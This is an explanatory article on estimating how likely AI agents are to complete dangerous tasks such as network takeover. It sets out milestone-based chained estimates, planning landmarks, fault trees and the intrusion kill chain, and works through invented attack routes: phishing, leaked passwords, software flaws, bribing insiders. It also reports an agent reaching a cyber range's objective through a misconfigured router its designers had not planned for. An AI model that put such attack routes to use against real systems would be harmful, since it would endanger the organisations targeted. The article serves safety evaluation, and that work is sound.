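# Milestones Defined as States Every Solution Must Pass Through

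## Milestones and the estimation of rare success

In evaluations of AI agents, a milestone is an intermediate point in a task at which the evaluator records progress. An agent here is a language model plus scaffolding, the software that repeatedly prompts the model and lets it run commands, write files or browse the web. The tasks that worry evaluators most, such as taking over a company's network or acquiring money and servers without human help, can take dozens of steps, and many agents have never finished such a task. Evaluators use milestones because these agents may still complete part of a task, and they would like to estimate from this partial progress how likely an agent is to finish.

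The usual procedure is to measure the agent's success rate at each milestone and multiply the rates. This is valid only if no agent can reach the goal without passing every milestone, but in many tasks an agent can skip one. One remedy is to define each milestone as a condition that every solution must bring about, without specifying how.

### Why evaluators want a probability

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put the danger thresholds of different AI companies on a common scale. For cyberattacks and biological weapons their scale is expected harm, which they calculate for each kind of attack as

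$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the expected harm from one success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year with an agent's help and that each success costs the victims $5 million. If $P$ is 1 in 400, the formula gives 25 successes and $125 million of damage. If $P$ is 1 in 4,000, the damage is $12.5 million. A tenfold error in $P$ is a tenfold error in the answer.

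Very small values of $P$ matter because $N$ can be very large. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives an extreme case in which more than a billion people run agents all the time, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion would still happen often. An evaluator who reports only that an agent "did not succeed" therefore gives a developer little information.

### What full runs can measure

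The obvious way to estimate $P$ is to give the agent the whole task many times and record how often it succeeds. A full run is one such attempt, made from the true start and judged by the final outcome. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the share of full runs that succeed is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. It also requires no theory of how the agent goes about the task.

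When success is common, a few full runs are enough to show that an agent can do a task, and milestones aren't needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model took over the network of a 32-step range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a harder range, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs.

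The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A short record of failures is not enough to distinguish a 1 in 50 chance of success from a 1 in 50,000 chance.

Take an agent whose true chance is 1 in 400, and give it a hundred full runs. The probability that all of them fail is

$$\left(\tfrac{399}{400}\right)^{100} \approx 0.78$$

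so in nearly four experiments out of five the evaluator sees no success and records an estimate of zero. In the remaining experiments the evaluator sees at least one success and records 1% or more, which is at least four times too high. No possible result of a hundred runs is the right answer, 0.25%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, the evaluator needs about 1,200 runs.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians for Zero Energy of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 per solve for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 1,200 runs would cost between $200,000 and $515,000 for one model on one task. Each new version would require the same expense again, because a later checkpoint of the same model can perform quite differently, as the two results on The Last Ones suggest.

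AISI also reports partial progress. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the first test, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. These averages rank the models and show where agents get stuck, but they are not probabilities of completing all 32 steps. An agent that completes half the steps on average might finish one run in fifty, or it might never finish because it can't pass a step at the halfway point.

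### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate a probability of success from partial progress. They used it where no full run had succeeded. The evaluator divides the task into milestones in a fixed order and, for each one, prepares a starting state in which all the earlier milestones have been reached. For example, the software is already installed and the account exists. The agent then tries several times to reach the next milestone from that state. DeepMind used ten runs per milestone in its tests of self-proliferation, meaning an agent's ability to obtain resources and spread without human help, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator multiplies the success rates of all the stages to get a chained estimate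 of the probability that the agent completes the whole task.

One of the DeepMind tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet. Its milestones were to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. These steps seem possible only in that order.

The multiplication uses conditional probability, the probability of one event among only the cases where another event has happened. For example, an agent might make 400 full runs at a task in which it must first get into a network and then copy a protected file. It gets in on 20 of the 400 runs and copies the file on 1 of those 20. The probability of getting in is 20/400, or 1 in 20. The probability of copying the file, given that the agent is in, is also 1 in 20, because the 380 runs that never got in are not counted. The product is 1 in 400, which is the share of all runs in which the file was copied.

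For a task with $n$ milestones, the last of which is the goal, Højmark and colleagues write the method as

$$P(\text{goal}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

where the bar reads "given". The stages need not be independent of one another. Anterola and colleagues make this point about their own model of cyberattacks, which has the same form: each factor already takes the success of the earlier stages for granted, so the product is just the chain rule of probability.

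In a hundred full runs at the two-stage task, about five get into the network, so the second stage gets about five trials, and most likely all of them fail. With a prepared start inside the network, the evaluator can give the second stage a hundred trials and expect about five successes. Measuring two rates of 5% is easier than measuring one of 0.25%, and the standard deviation of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true value, falls from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16. Højmark and colleagues prove that, in general, if each milestone gets as many samples as there would be full runs, the product of the estimated rates never has a larger variance than the direct count. Each sample also covers only part of the task, so it tends to use fewer resources than a full run.

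The prepared starts can come from a person or from the agent itself. Phuong and colleagues used a "golden" solution, written by a person, up to the milestone in question. Højmark and colleagues mostly drew at random from the agent's own successful runs at the previous stage. The choice matters because the evaluator needs the agent's success rate from the states it would actually reach. A person's tidy working directory may make the next stage easier than the agent's messier one would, or harder if the agent has to work with code it did not write.

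### The assumption that every success takes the same road

The product is the probability that the agent passes every milestone, including the goal, in the given order. To use it as the probability of reaching the goal by any means, an evaluator has to assume that the two are equal. Højmark and colleagues state that the method assumes an agent can solve the task only by completing all the milestones in a specific order. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the same assumption a formal condition of their mathematical model, in which the agent skips no milestone and no alternative route exists.

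A route, here, is one sequence of actions and states that leads from the start to the goal. The assumption does not forbid variety between milestones. An agent may download its wallet software from any site it likes. What the assumption rules out is a bypass, a successful route that never passes through one of the milestones. In full, for any task,

$$P(\text{goal}) = P(\text{goal, with all milestones in order}) + P(\text{goal, some other way})$$

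and the chained estimate covers only the first term. Even with perfect measurements at every stage, then, it comes out too low whenever the second term is above zero. For a safety evaluation this is the wrong direction in which to err.

The assumption can fail because of the order of the milestones alone. In another DeepMind task, which asked the agent to build a small web product, the second milestone was signing up for an online data service and the third was installing Flask, a common toolkit for websites. An agent that installs Flask first will finish just as well, but it has not followed the prescribed order.

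### Actions and states

Many bypasses exist only because of how the evaluator worded the milestone. For example, if an agent's goal is to copy a file from a company's server, the evaluator might write the first milestone as "obtain a password by phishing" (tricking an employee with a false message). This is an action milestone, which the agent meets by performing a prescribed step. The evaluator might instead write "hold credentials that the target system accepts". This is a state milestone, which the agent meets when the condition is true, regardless of how that happened.

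Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent makes 1,000 full runs and three routes turn up. In some runs it phishes an employee. In others it finds a working password in a configuration file that an engineer published by mistake. In a few it exploits a flaw in the server's software and reads the file without logging in.

| Route | Runs in which the agent gets a working password | Runs in which it copies the file | Meets "obtain a password by phishing" | Meets "hold credentials that the target system accepts" |
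|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Published configuration file | 100 | 20 | no | yes |
| Flaw in the server software | 0 | 10 | no | no |

The agent copies the file in 40 of 1,000 runs, so its true success rate is 4%. With the action milestone, 50 runs pass the first stage and 10 of those reach the goal, so the product of the two stage rates is 1%. With the state milestone, 150 runs pass the first stage and 30 of those reach the goal, so the product is 3%. The agent's behavior is the same in both cases, but an evaluator who uses the action milestone marks as failures 100 runs in which the agent held a working password. The bypass share, the fraction of all successes that skip the milestone, is 75% for the action and 25% for the state.

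Practitioners have arrived at similar advice. In the model of Anterola and colleagues, the initial access stage succeeds if either phishing or exploiting a vulnerability succeeds, so the stage represents a condition rather than one technique. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers who test coding agents, recommends strictly checking for a particular step only in simple tasks with one best solution. For harder tasks, where a model may take "an unexpected but entirely correct path", it recommends checking the outcome.

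But the state milestone still misses a quarter of the successes, as the third row of the table shows. This happens because an agent can get the file without credentials, not because of how the milestone is worded.

Something similar happened on Zero Energy. AISI planted no route through that network and gave the agents only an objective, which was itself a state. They had to recover the password hash, a scrambled stored form of the password, of the built-in administrator account in the company's research domain. AISI had meant the agents to break into the network's external hosts first, but Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the model fake connections from inside the range and reach the protected services directly. This route skips the state "controls an external host", so an evaluator who had used that state as the first milestone of a chain would have missed any success that came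 this way. With the broader state "can reach the protected internal services" as the milestone, the evaluator would have counted it.

An evaluator can always broaden a state until every success passes through it. In the file server example, all three routes pass through "can read files on the server". But that state is very nearly the goal, so using it as a milestone does little to break a rare event into more common ones. A useful milestone is well short of the goal and still unavoidable, and a task may or may not have one. An evaluator with a chained estimate therefore needs to know when a task has such a milestone, and how wrong the estimate is when it doesn't.

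## What makes a state unavoidable

Whether a task has an unavoidable state depends on which routes lead to its goal. An evaluator can draw these routes as a graph, where each node is a state the agent can be in and each arrow, or edge, is an action that takes it from one state to another. A route is a path along the arrows from the start to the goal, and an unavoidable state, or bottleneck state, is a node on every such path.

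Graph theorists call an unavoidable node a dominator of the goal. *Dominator Tree Certification and Independent Spanning Trees* (Georgiadis and Tarjan, 2012) defines a node $v$ as dominating a node $w$ if every path from the start to $w$ contains $v$. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, use dominators to work out which parts of a program must run before others.

### Deleting one node at a time

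A node is a bottleneck if deleting it leaves no path from the start to the goal. The table applies this test to the task of copying a protected file from a company's server. At first the server's software has no flaw, so the agent has to log in. The last column adds one edge, from S to F, for a flaw that lets an outsider read files without logging in.

| Node | What the agent has achieved | Next nodes | Can it reach G without this node? | With the edge S → F added |
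|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Nothing yet (the start) | A, B | no | no |
| A | An employee has opened its false login page | C | yes | yes |
| B | It has found a published configuration file | C | yes | yes |
| C | It holds a working password | D, E | no | **yes** |
| D | It has logged in to the web portal | F | yes | yes |
| E | It has logged in to the remote desktop | F | yes | yes |
| F | It can read files on the server | G | no | no |
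| G | It has a copy of the file (the goal) | none | no | no |

Without A the agent can go through B, and without D it can go through E. Without C it can still reach A and B but go no further. So the original graph has two bottlenecks between start and goal, C and F. The new edge opens the path S → F → G, which avoids C. F is still a bottleneck because the only edge into G comes from it. If the company had also left a backup copy of the file on a public website, an edge would run straight from S to G, leaving no bottleneck.

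Adding an edge can remove bottlenecks but never create one, because it adds paths without removing any. A single edge can remove many bottlenecks at once. Georgiadis, Italiano and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Dynamic Dominators*, describe a graph with eight nodes in a row, where the only way to the last node is through all the others. Adding an edge from the first node to the last makes all six nodes in between avoidable.

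An evaluator can also rule out every candidate at once by finding two successful routes that share only the start and the goal. Menger's theorem, which Georgiadis and Tarjan use, guarantees that such a pair exists whenever no node in between is a bottleneck.

### Landmarks

The eight-node graph is coarse. Node F covers every situation in which the agent can read files on the server, whatever else is true. A full description of the network would need a separate node for each combination of facts, and 40 true-or-false facts give more than a trillion combinations. Hardly any of these complete states would be a bottleneck, because opening one irrelevant file would put the agent in a different state. A state milestone avoids this problem because it is a condition that many complete states satisfy. Testing a milestone therefore means deleting all of those states together.

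Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from a formal description of a task. Its researchers call an unavoidable condition a landmark. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, describe a task by the facts $I$ that are true at the start, the facts $G$ that make up the goal, and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false. Logging in to the portal, for instance, has the precondition "holds a working password" and makes "logged in to the portal" true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to $G$. A fact $L$ is a landmark if, for every plan $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$, there is some $i$ from 0 to $n$ such that

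$$L \in \text{Result}(I, \langle a_1, \dots, a_i \rangle)$$

where Result is the set of facts that are true after the first $i$ actions. In words, $L$ is true at some point in every plan. It does not have to stay true. An agent that loses its password after logging in has still passed "holds a working password".

Setting $i$ to 0 shows that every fact true at the start is a landmark, and setting it to $n$ shows the same for every fact in the goal. If a task has no plan, every fact is a landmark, because there is no plan to serve as a counterexample. An evaluator who has overlooked the only workable attack could therefore appear to prove that any milestone is necessary.

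A landmark is necessary for success, but reaching it does not always bring the goal closer. In *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) warn that a planner that pursues landmarks one by one can end up in a state from which it cannot reach the goal. For example, an agent might get its password in a way that alerts the security team.

### Landmarks with alternatives

Sometimes every solution must make at least one of several facts true, but no particular one of them is unavoidable. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010), which describes a planning program, gives the example of a box that has to travel by air to another city when two planes are available. Neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, but "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is. This is a disjunctive landmark, and a milestone of the same form is a disjunctive milestone.

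An algorithm can build such landmarks step by step. It takes a known landmark, lists every action that could bring it about for the first time, and picks one precondition from each action. Since the agent has to perform one of these actions, at least one of the chosen facts must be true beforehand.

On the file server, "can read files" is a landmark even with the flaw. The agent can reach that state by logging in, which requires a working password, or by attacking the flaw, which requires a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). So "holds a working password or a working exploit" is a disjunctive landmark. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, all 40 successful runs would pass through this landmark, including the 10 in which the agent never had a password.

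How often alternatives help depends on the graph. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Finding All Double-Vertex Dominators of a Given Vertex* (Teslenko and Dubrova, 2015) calls single dominators "too rare" to be of much use in the graphs of electronic circuits and turns to pairs of nodes that together block every path, which are more common. According to *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023), a search method that accepts disjunctions finds more landmarks than an older method that looks only for single facts. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so Richter and Westphal keep only disjunctions of at most four facts, all of the same type.

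### The order of landmarks

A chained estimate also needs its milestones to come in a fixed order. Richter and Westphal define three orderings, which differ in how closely the earlier landmark has to precede the later one:

- A **natural** ordering means that the earlier landmark is true at some time before the later one. The box has to be in the local truck at some time before it reaches its address in the other city.
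- A **greedy-necessary** ordering means that the earlier landmark is true in the step just before the later one becomes true for the first time. The box has to be in the truck just before it first arrives at the local airport. It could later leave and come back by plane, so this need not hold for every arrival.
- A **necessary** ordering means that the earlier landmark is true just before the later one every time the later one becomes true. An example from Hoffmann and colleagues is a robot hand that stacks blocks. It must be holding block C just before C comes to rest on block A, however often that happens.

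Every necessary ordering is also greedy-necessary, and every greedy-necessary ordering is natural. A natural ordering is enough to guarantee that successful runs reach the milestones in the evaluator's order, but the earlier condition may no longer hold when the agent reaches the later one. An evaluator who prepares a starting state for the next stage should not assume it does.

Two landmarks may also have no order at all, like the data-service account and the Flask toolkit in DeepMind's web product task.

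An order can be sensible without being compulsory. Planning researchers call an ordering "reasonable" when reversing it would mean doing something twice. For example, loading the box before driving the truck to the airport saves a trip, but the truck can also drive there empty, then come back and fetch the box. Hoffmann and colleagues show that insisting on reasonable orderings can make a task impossible, as it would in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another.

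### Why landmarks are hard to identify

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after an extremely long time.

Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning task has a plan, which is PSPACE-complete. Suppose we add two actions to any planning task, one that makes a new fact $L$ true and another that leads from $L$ straight to the goal. If the original task has a plan, that plan still reaches the goal without $L$, so $L$ is not a landmark. Otherwise, the new actions are the only way to the goal, and $L$ is a landmark. Testing whether $L$ is a landmark therefore determines whether the original task has a plan.

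No fast method is known for problems of this kind. PSPACE includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast, general test for landmarks would therefore prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can also be solved quickly. Lance Fortnow describes this question as open and says he believes that P and NP are different (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

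The deletion test took only a few lines of a table because its graph was small. Georgiadis and Tarjan note that algorithms can find all the dominators in a graph in time proportional to the graph's size, but a task description with 40 facts, which fits on a page, can have a full graph of a trillion nodes.

### A cheap test that errs in one direction

Planners get around this by testing a simplified task. Hoffmann and colleagues check a candidate fact $L$ as follows:

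1. Remove every action that makes $L$ true.
2. Change the remaining actions so that they never make anything false.
3. Start with the facts that are true at the beginning. Add everything that the available actions can make true, and repeat until nothing new appears.
4. If the goal is not among the collected facts, $L$ is a landmark.

With 40 facts, step 3 takes at most 40 rounds, because each round must add at least one fact. When we test "holds a working password" on the server without a flaw, the set grows to include the false login page and the configuration file, then stops without including the goal, so the password is a landmark. On the server with the flaw, the set soon includes "can read files" and then the goal, so the test doesn't prove that the password is a landmark.

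The test never produces a false landmark if the list of actions is correct. Any real plan that avoids $L$ would also work in the simplified task, where nothing the agent gains is ever lost. So if the simplified task has no solution without $L$, the real task has none either.

However, the test can miss a true landmark. Suppose an agent has $100 and needs both a server and a phone number, each of which costs $100. It has to earn more money, so "has been paid by a customer" is a landmark. In the simplified task, spending the $100 does not use it up, so the agent can buy both without a customer and the test misses the landmark.

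Planners can recover some of the missed landmarks by treating groups of facts as single units, which preserves some of the information about which facts actions make false. But *Relevance Score* (2024) points out that the problem grows exponentially with the size of the groups, so many methods use the simplification despite its limits.

Other shortcuts do produce false landmarks. To find candidates, Hoffmann and colleagues work backward from the goal and look for preconditions shared by the actions that can achieve it earliest. In their example, a traveler can go from A to D either through E or by a longer road through B and C. The search reaches D by the short road first, so "at E" becomes a candidate landmark. The four-step test then removes it, because the traveler can still reach D without entering E. An evaluator who derives milestones from one known solution can make the same mistake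 and has no automatic test to catch it.

### Unavoidable but uninformative

Finding more landmarks does not always help with goal recognition, which means guessing an agent's goal from the actions it has taken. A landmark shared by many possible goals does little to tell them apart. *The More the Merrier* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) compared five ways of finding landmarks for goal recognition. Applying the simplified test to every fact gave an average of 36.9 landmarks per problem, while the other four methods gave between 18.8 and 23.5. The method that best balanced including the right goal with keeping the list of guesses short found only 20.6.

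For estimating a probability, what counts is how well a landmark divides the task. If $M$ is a landmark, every success passes through it, so

$$P(\text{goal}) = P(M) \times P(\text{goal} \mid M)$$

If a task succeeds 1 time in 400, the formula gives 1 × 1/400 when $M$ is already true at the start and 1/400 × 1 when $M$ is the goal. In both cases, success at one stage is as rare as success at the whole task. The same is nearly true of a milestone just short of the goal, such as "can read files on the server". A milestone that splits the task into 1/20 × 1/20 makes both stages much easier to measure.

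Broadening a milestone makes it more likely to be unavoidable. Every route that passes through "holds a working password" also passes through "holds a working password or a working exploit", so adding alternatives can remove bypasses but not create them. It also makes the milestone easier to reach. An evaluator might eventually broaden it to "holds a password, an exploit or the name of an employee". If 95% of runs reach that point, the remaining stage has a success rate of about 1 in 380, which is only slightly higher than the rate for the whole task, so the milestone barely helps the evaluator.

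### Actions missing from the model

These proofs cover only the actions on the evaluator's list. "Holds a working password" was provably a bottleneck in the first version of the graph, but the proof stopped applying when the server turned out to have a flaw that the graph had no edge for. On the Zero Energy range, a graph of the attacks that AISI intended would have shown "controls an external host" as a bottleneck, but the misconfigured router added an edge that the range's designers had not planned.

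Leaving out an action is a more dangerous error than those of the simplified test, which can only overlook a useful milestone. A missing action can make an avoidable state look unavoidable, and the chained estimate is then too low. Including an action that the agent could not really perform doesn't cause this problem, since extra actions can only remove landmarks. It is therefore safer to include an action when it is unclear whether it is possible.

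According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), most methods that use landmarks assume a complete and correct description of the actions. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) relaxes this assumption by including preconditions and effects that an action might have, and it separates definite landmarks from possible ones. This helps when the modeler knows which details are uncertain, but not with an attack that nobody has thought of. An agent that can write and run its own programs also has no fixed list of actions.

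Even if a model includes every action, a state that seems unavoidable may not be if some of the actions' outcomes are missing. Chan and colleagues replace each action that has uncertain outcomes with several deterministic actions, one for each possible outcome. They prove that every landmark of the resulting task is also a landmark of the original. The proof doesn't use probabilities, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance matters as much as a likely one. Suppose the modeler assumes that an employee who gets a false message will either ignore it or give away a password. If an employee might also reply with the protected file attached, the agent can reach the goal without a password and without ever being able to read files on the server.

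## Cut sets in fault trees and stages in kill chains

Safety engineers also need to find every way something can happen, and they do this by working backward from the outcome with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. An evaluator can draw a fault tree for an attack, with the attacker's success as the unwanted event, and then work out which states every attack requires.

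### How a fault tree works

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out fault tree analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) described the 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on the subject. The analyst picks an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and asks what would immediately cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause, stopping at basic events, which need no further breakdown.

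Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND-gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur. For example, a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. The output of an OR-gate occurs if at least one input does. For example, a valve is closed when it should be open if its hardware failed, a worker left it shut, or someone closed it for a test.

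Vesely and colleagues stress that the inputs of an AND-gate together cause the output, while each input of an OR-gate is a more specific description of the output, not a cause of it. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" is one case of "the valve is closed", and "the agent got a password by phishing" is one case of "the agent holds a working password". An action milestone is often an input of an OR-gate, and the matching state milestone is the gate's output.

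A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but are not enough if any one of them is missing. When the top event is an attacker's success, each minimal cut set lists the events one route needs, but not their order. The handbook has a special symbol, the PRIORITY AND-gate, for events that must happen in sequence, but analysts seldom need it. An evaluator who wants a chained estimate has to establish the order separately.

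### Four routes to one file

Suppose that the company with the protected file now asks for a one-time code at login, in addition to a password. An attack involves five basic events, whose letters do not match the nodes of the earlier graph:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | An employee types a password into the agent's false login page |
| B | The agent finds a working password in a published configuration file |
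| C | The agent gets a one-time login code |
| D | The agent finds the login page of the web portal, which leads to the file |
| E | The agent finds the login page of the remote desktop, which also leads to the file |

The agent needs a password, a code and a place to use them, so the top event is (A or B) and C and (D or E). Vesely and colleagues write "or" as a plus sign and "and" as a dot, which lets an analyst multiply out the brackets as in ordinary algebra:

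$$(A+B)\cdot C\cdot (D+E) = A\cdot C\cdot D + A\cdot C\cdot E + B\cdot C\cdot D + B\cdot C\cdot E$$

The minimal cut sets are therefore {A, C, D}, {A, C, E}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}. C is in all four, so the agent cannot succeed without a code. A, B, D and E are in two each, so the agent can still succeed without any single one of them.

"Holds a working password" is an intermediate event, not a basic one, and is the output of the OR-gate that joins A and B. A causes it in {A, C, D} and {A, C, E}, and B causes it in the other two sets. The agent therefore needs a password, but either A or B can supply it. Likewise, it needs a login page that leads to the file, but either the portal or the remote desktop works.

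This is the formal reason for defining milestones as states. When an agent can choose between several actions, each action is missing from some cut sets, and only the condition they share is met on every route.

The same test works for any event in a tree made of AND-gates and OR-gates. The evaluator takes one minimal cut set, supposes that its events and no other basic events occur, and checks whether the event being tested also occurs. The event is required if it occurs for every minimal cut set. Checking the minimal cut sets is enough because any way of reaching the top event includes all the events of at least one of them, and additional events cannot undo their effect.

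A required state may be missing from the diagram. Vesely and colleagues show that one tree can be drawn in many equivalent ways, all with the same minimal cut sets. For instance, an evaluator who reads reports of four attacks might draw an OR-gate at the top and an AND-gate below it for each attack. No box would be labeled "holds a working password", since each branch would show either phishing or the configuration file. The evaluator would have to regroup the branches to find the milestone.

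### Two opposite meanings of "cut"

In graph theory, a cut is a set of nodes or edges whose removal blocks every path. In a fault tree, a cut set is a set of events that together cause the top event. The two meanings agree when the top event is a stoppage. In an example from the handbook, water flows to a reactor through a valve and either of two pumps, and the top event is "no flow of water to reactor". The two minimal cut sets are "the valve is closed" and "both pumps fail", each of which cuts off the water.

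The handbook also defines a minimal path set, a smallest set of basic events that rules out the top event if all of them are prevented. In the water system, preventing both "the valve is closed" and "pump 1 fails" is enough, because water can then flow through the valve and pump 1.

When the top event is an attacker's success, each cut set is a route to it, and preventing every event in any one path set blocks all the routes. An analyst can find the path sets by swapping the AND-gates and OR-gates and computing the cut sets of the new tree. For the file, this gives (A and B) or C or (D and E), so the minimal path sets are {A, B}, {C} and {D, E}.

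| Role in the attack | Name in a graph of routes | Name in a fault tree for the attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for the agent to succeed | Path | Cut set, such as {A, C, D} |
| Blocks every route if the defender prevents all of it | Cut | Path set, such as {A, B} |
| Blocks every route by itself | Bottleneck | One-event path set, here {C} |

A one-event cut set is therefore a sufficient event, and a one-event path set is a necessary event. An evaluator who looks for bottlenecks among the one-event cut sets will find shortcuts instead.

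Path sets also provide a list of milestones. If preventing both A and B rules out success, every success must include at least one of them. "A or B" is then a milestone of the same kind as the planners' disjunctive landmarks. Every minimal path set gives a milestone, so the file task has three: "A or B", "C" and "D or E".

### Adding a shortcut

Now add the public backup copy that left the earlier graph without a bottleneck, and let F be the event that the agent finds it. The top event becomes

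$$(A+B)\cdot C\cdot (D+E) + F$$

The tree has a fifth minimal cut set, {F}, which does not contain C. An agent that finds the backup copy needs neither a password nor a login page, so none of the old milestones is required any more.

The minimal path sets are now {A, B, F}, {C, F} and {D, E, F}. Conditions such as "has a one-time code or has found the backup copy" are still formally required, but an agent that has found the backup copy already has the file, so on that route the milestone and the goal are the same event.

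The new route consists of a single step, F, which completes the task. A condition that holds on every route must therefore either be true from the start or become true on this route only when the agent reaches the goal. If a proper milestone must fall between the start and the goal on every route, the task no longer has any.

This result depends on treating F as a single event. Vesely and colleagues use the term "limit of resolution" for the level at which an analyst stops dividing events. Suppose finding the copy takes two steps, learning the address of a forgotten website and then guessing the name of a folder. Every route then passes through the state "has a one-time code or knows the address of the forgotten website" before reaching the goal.

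The analyst also has to think of F. Vesely and colleagues point out that a fault tree covers only the faults its author considers most credible, and they saw students overlook an important one in a classroom exercise. In the exercise, a pump fills a tank in 60 seconds, and a pressure switch then cuts the power to a relay called K2, which stops the pump. The tank bursts if the pump keeps running. The students' most common mistake was to go straight from "the tank bursts" to the pressure switch, which left out the possibility that K2 itself sticks.

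Under the handbook's failure probabilities, K2 accounts for 86% of the risk. The chance of a burst is about 35 in a million with K2 in the tree and about 5 in a million without it. The handbook's remedy is to trace back one immediate cause at a time, from the burst to the running pump, the motor, its power supply and finally K2.

### The intrusion kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided network attacks into stages that they considered necessary. They worked at Lockheed Martin, a US defense contractor, and were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal sensitive information. Their intrusion kill chain has seven phases:

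1. **Reconnaissance:** The attacker researches and selects targets.
2. **Weaponization:** The attacker combines an exploit with a remote access trojan, a program that gives control from a distance, in a file such as a PDF.
3. **Delivery:** The attacker sends this payload to the target, most often as an email attachment, through a website or on a USB drive.
4. **Exploitation:** The attacker's code runs, usually because of a software flaw but sometimes because a user was tricked.
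5. **Installation:** The attacker installs the trojan or another backdoor to keep access.
6. **Command and control:** The infected machine contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker can now operate it directly.
7. **Actions on objectives:** The attacker does what the attack was for, typically copying data out.

The term "kill chain" comes from US military doctrine, which describes an attack on a target as a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues argue that computer intrusions work the same way. The attacker must get through every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary".

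In a fault tree, the kill chain would be a PRIORITY AND-gate with seven inputs, one for each phase. Its only minimal cut set would contain all seven phases, and each phase would be a path set by itself. The phases would therefore be nearly ideal milestones for an evaluator.

The claim is true partly by definition. Hutchins and colleagues describe an intrusion as an attack in which someone must develop a payload to cross a trusted boundary, establish a presence inside and act from there. Stealing a file without a payload is not an intrusion in this sense. The model can therefore be right about intrusions and still leave out many ways to steal a file.

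Their own illustration, which follows three attempts by the same attacker over seven months, also shows that blocking one way of completing a phase does not block the phase. In December the defenders block the delivery. In March the attacker uses the same exploit but changes the payload and the means of delivery, so the defenses at those two phases no longer work. The attempt still fails because the defenders have at least one other mitigation in place. Delivery is the output of an OR-gate, and the December defense blocked only some of its inputs.

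### Attackers who skip phases

Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that several of the chain's phases are optional. Exploitation matters only if the attacker uses an exploit, and installation only if the attacker uses malware. Engel also listed threats that the chain does not cover, including insiders and attackers who connect remotely without any payload. Engel founded a company that looks for unusual behavior inside networks, and the article recommends that kind of product. The objection still holds, though, because an attacker with a working password may need neither an exploit nor malware.

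Others objected specifically to how the model treats insiders. Malone (2016), in *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, quotes Patrick Reidy of the FBI, who called the model excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". Stolte (2018), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, made the same criticism. An employee who copies a file using an account with legitimate access skips weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, and command and control.

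Supply-chain attackers skip fewer stages. They tamper with a supplier's software, which the victims then install, as in the attack on SolarWinds' Orion software discovered in 2020. Those attackers got their code running inside customers' networks without needing to exploit a flaw in each one, but they then had to communicate with that code. A milestone defined as "exploits a flaw in the target's software" would have missed this route, while "runs code inside the target's network" would have included it.

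Defining milestones as states also resolves part of the insider objection. An employee has access to the network from the start without breaking in, so the milestone "has access to the network" is already met and that stage has a success rate of 1. The same is true of an AI agent that a company has given an account on its network. An agent that starts outside can also acquire an insider's access, for example by bribing an employee, so an evaluator should include insiders in the tree even when the agent isn't one.

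### ATT&CK has goals without a sequence

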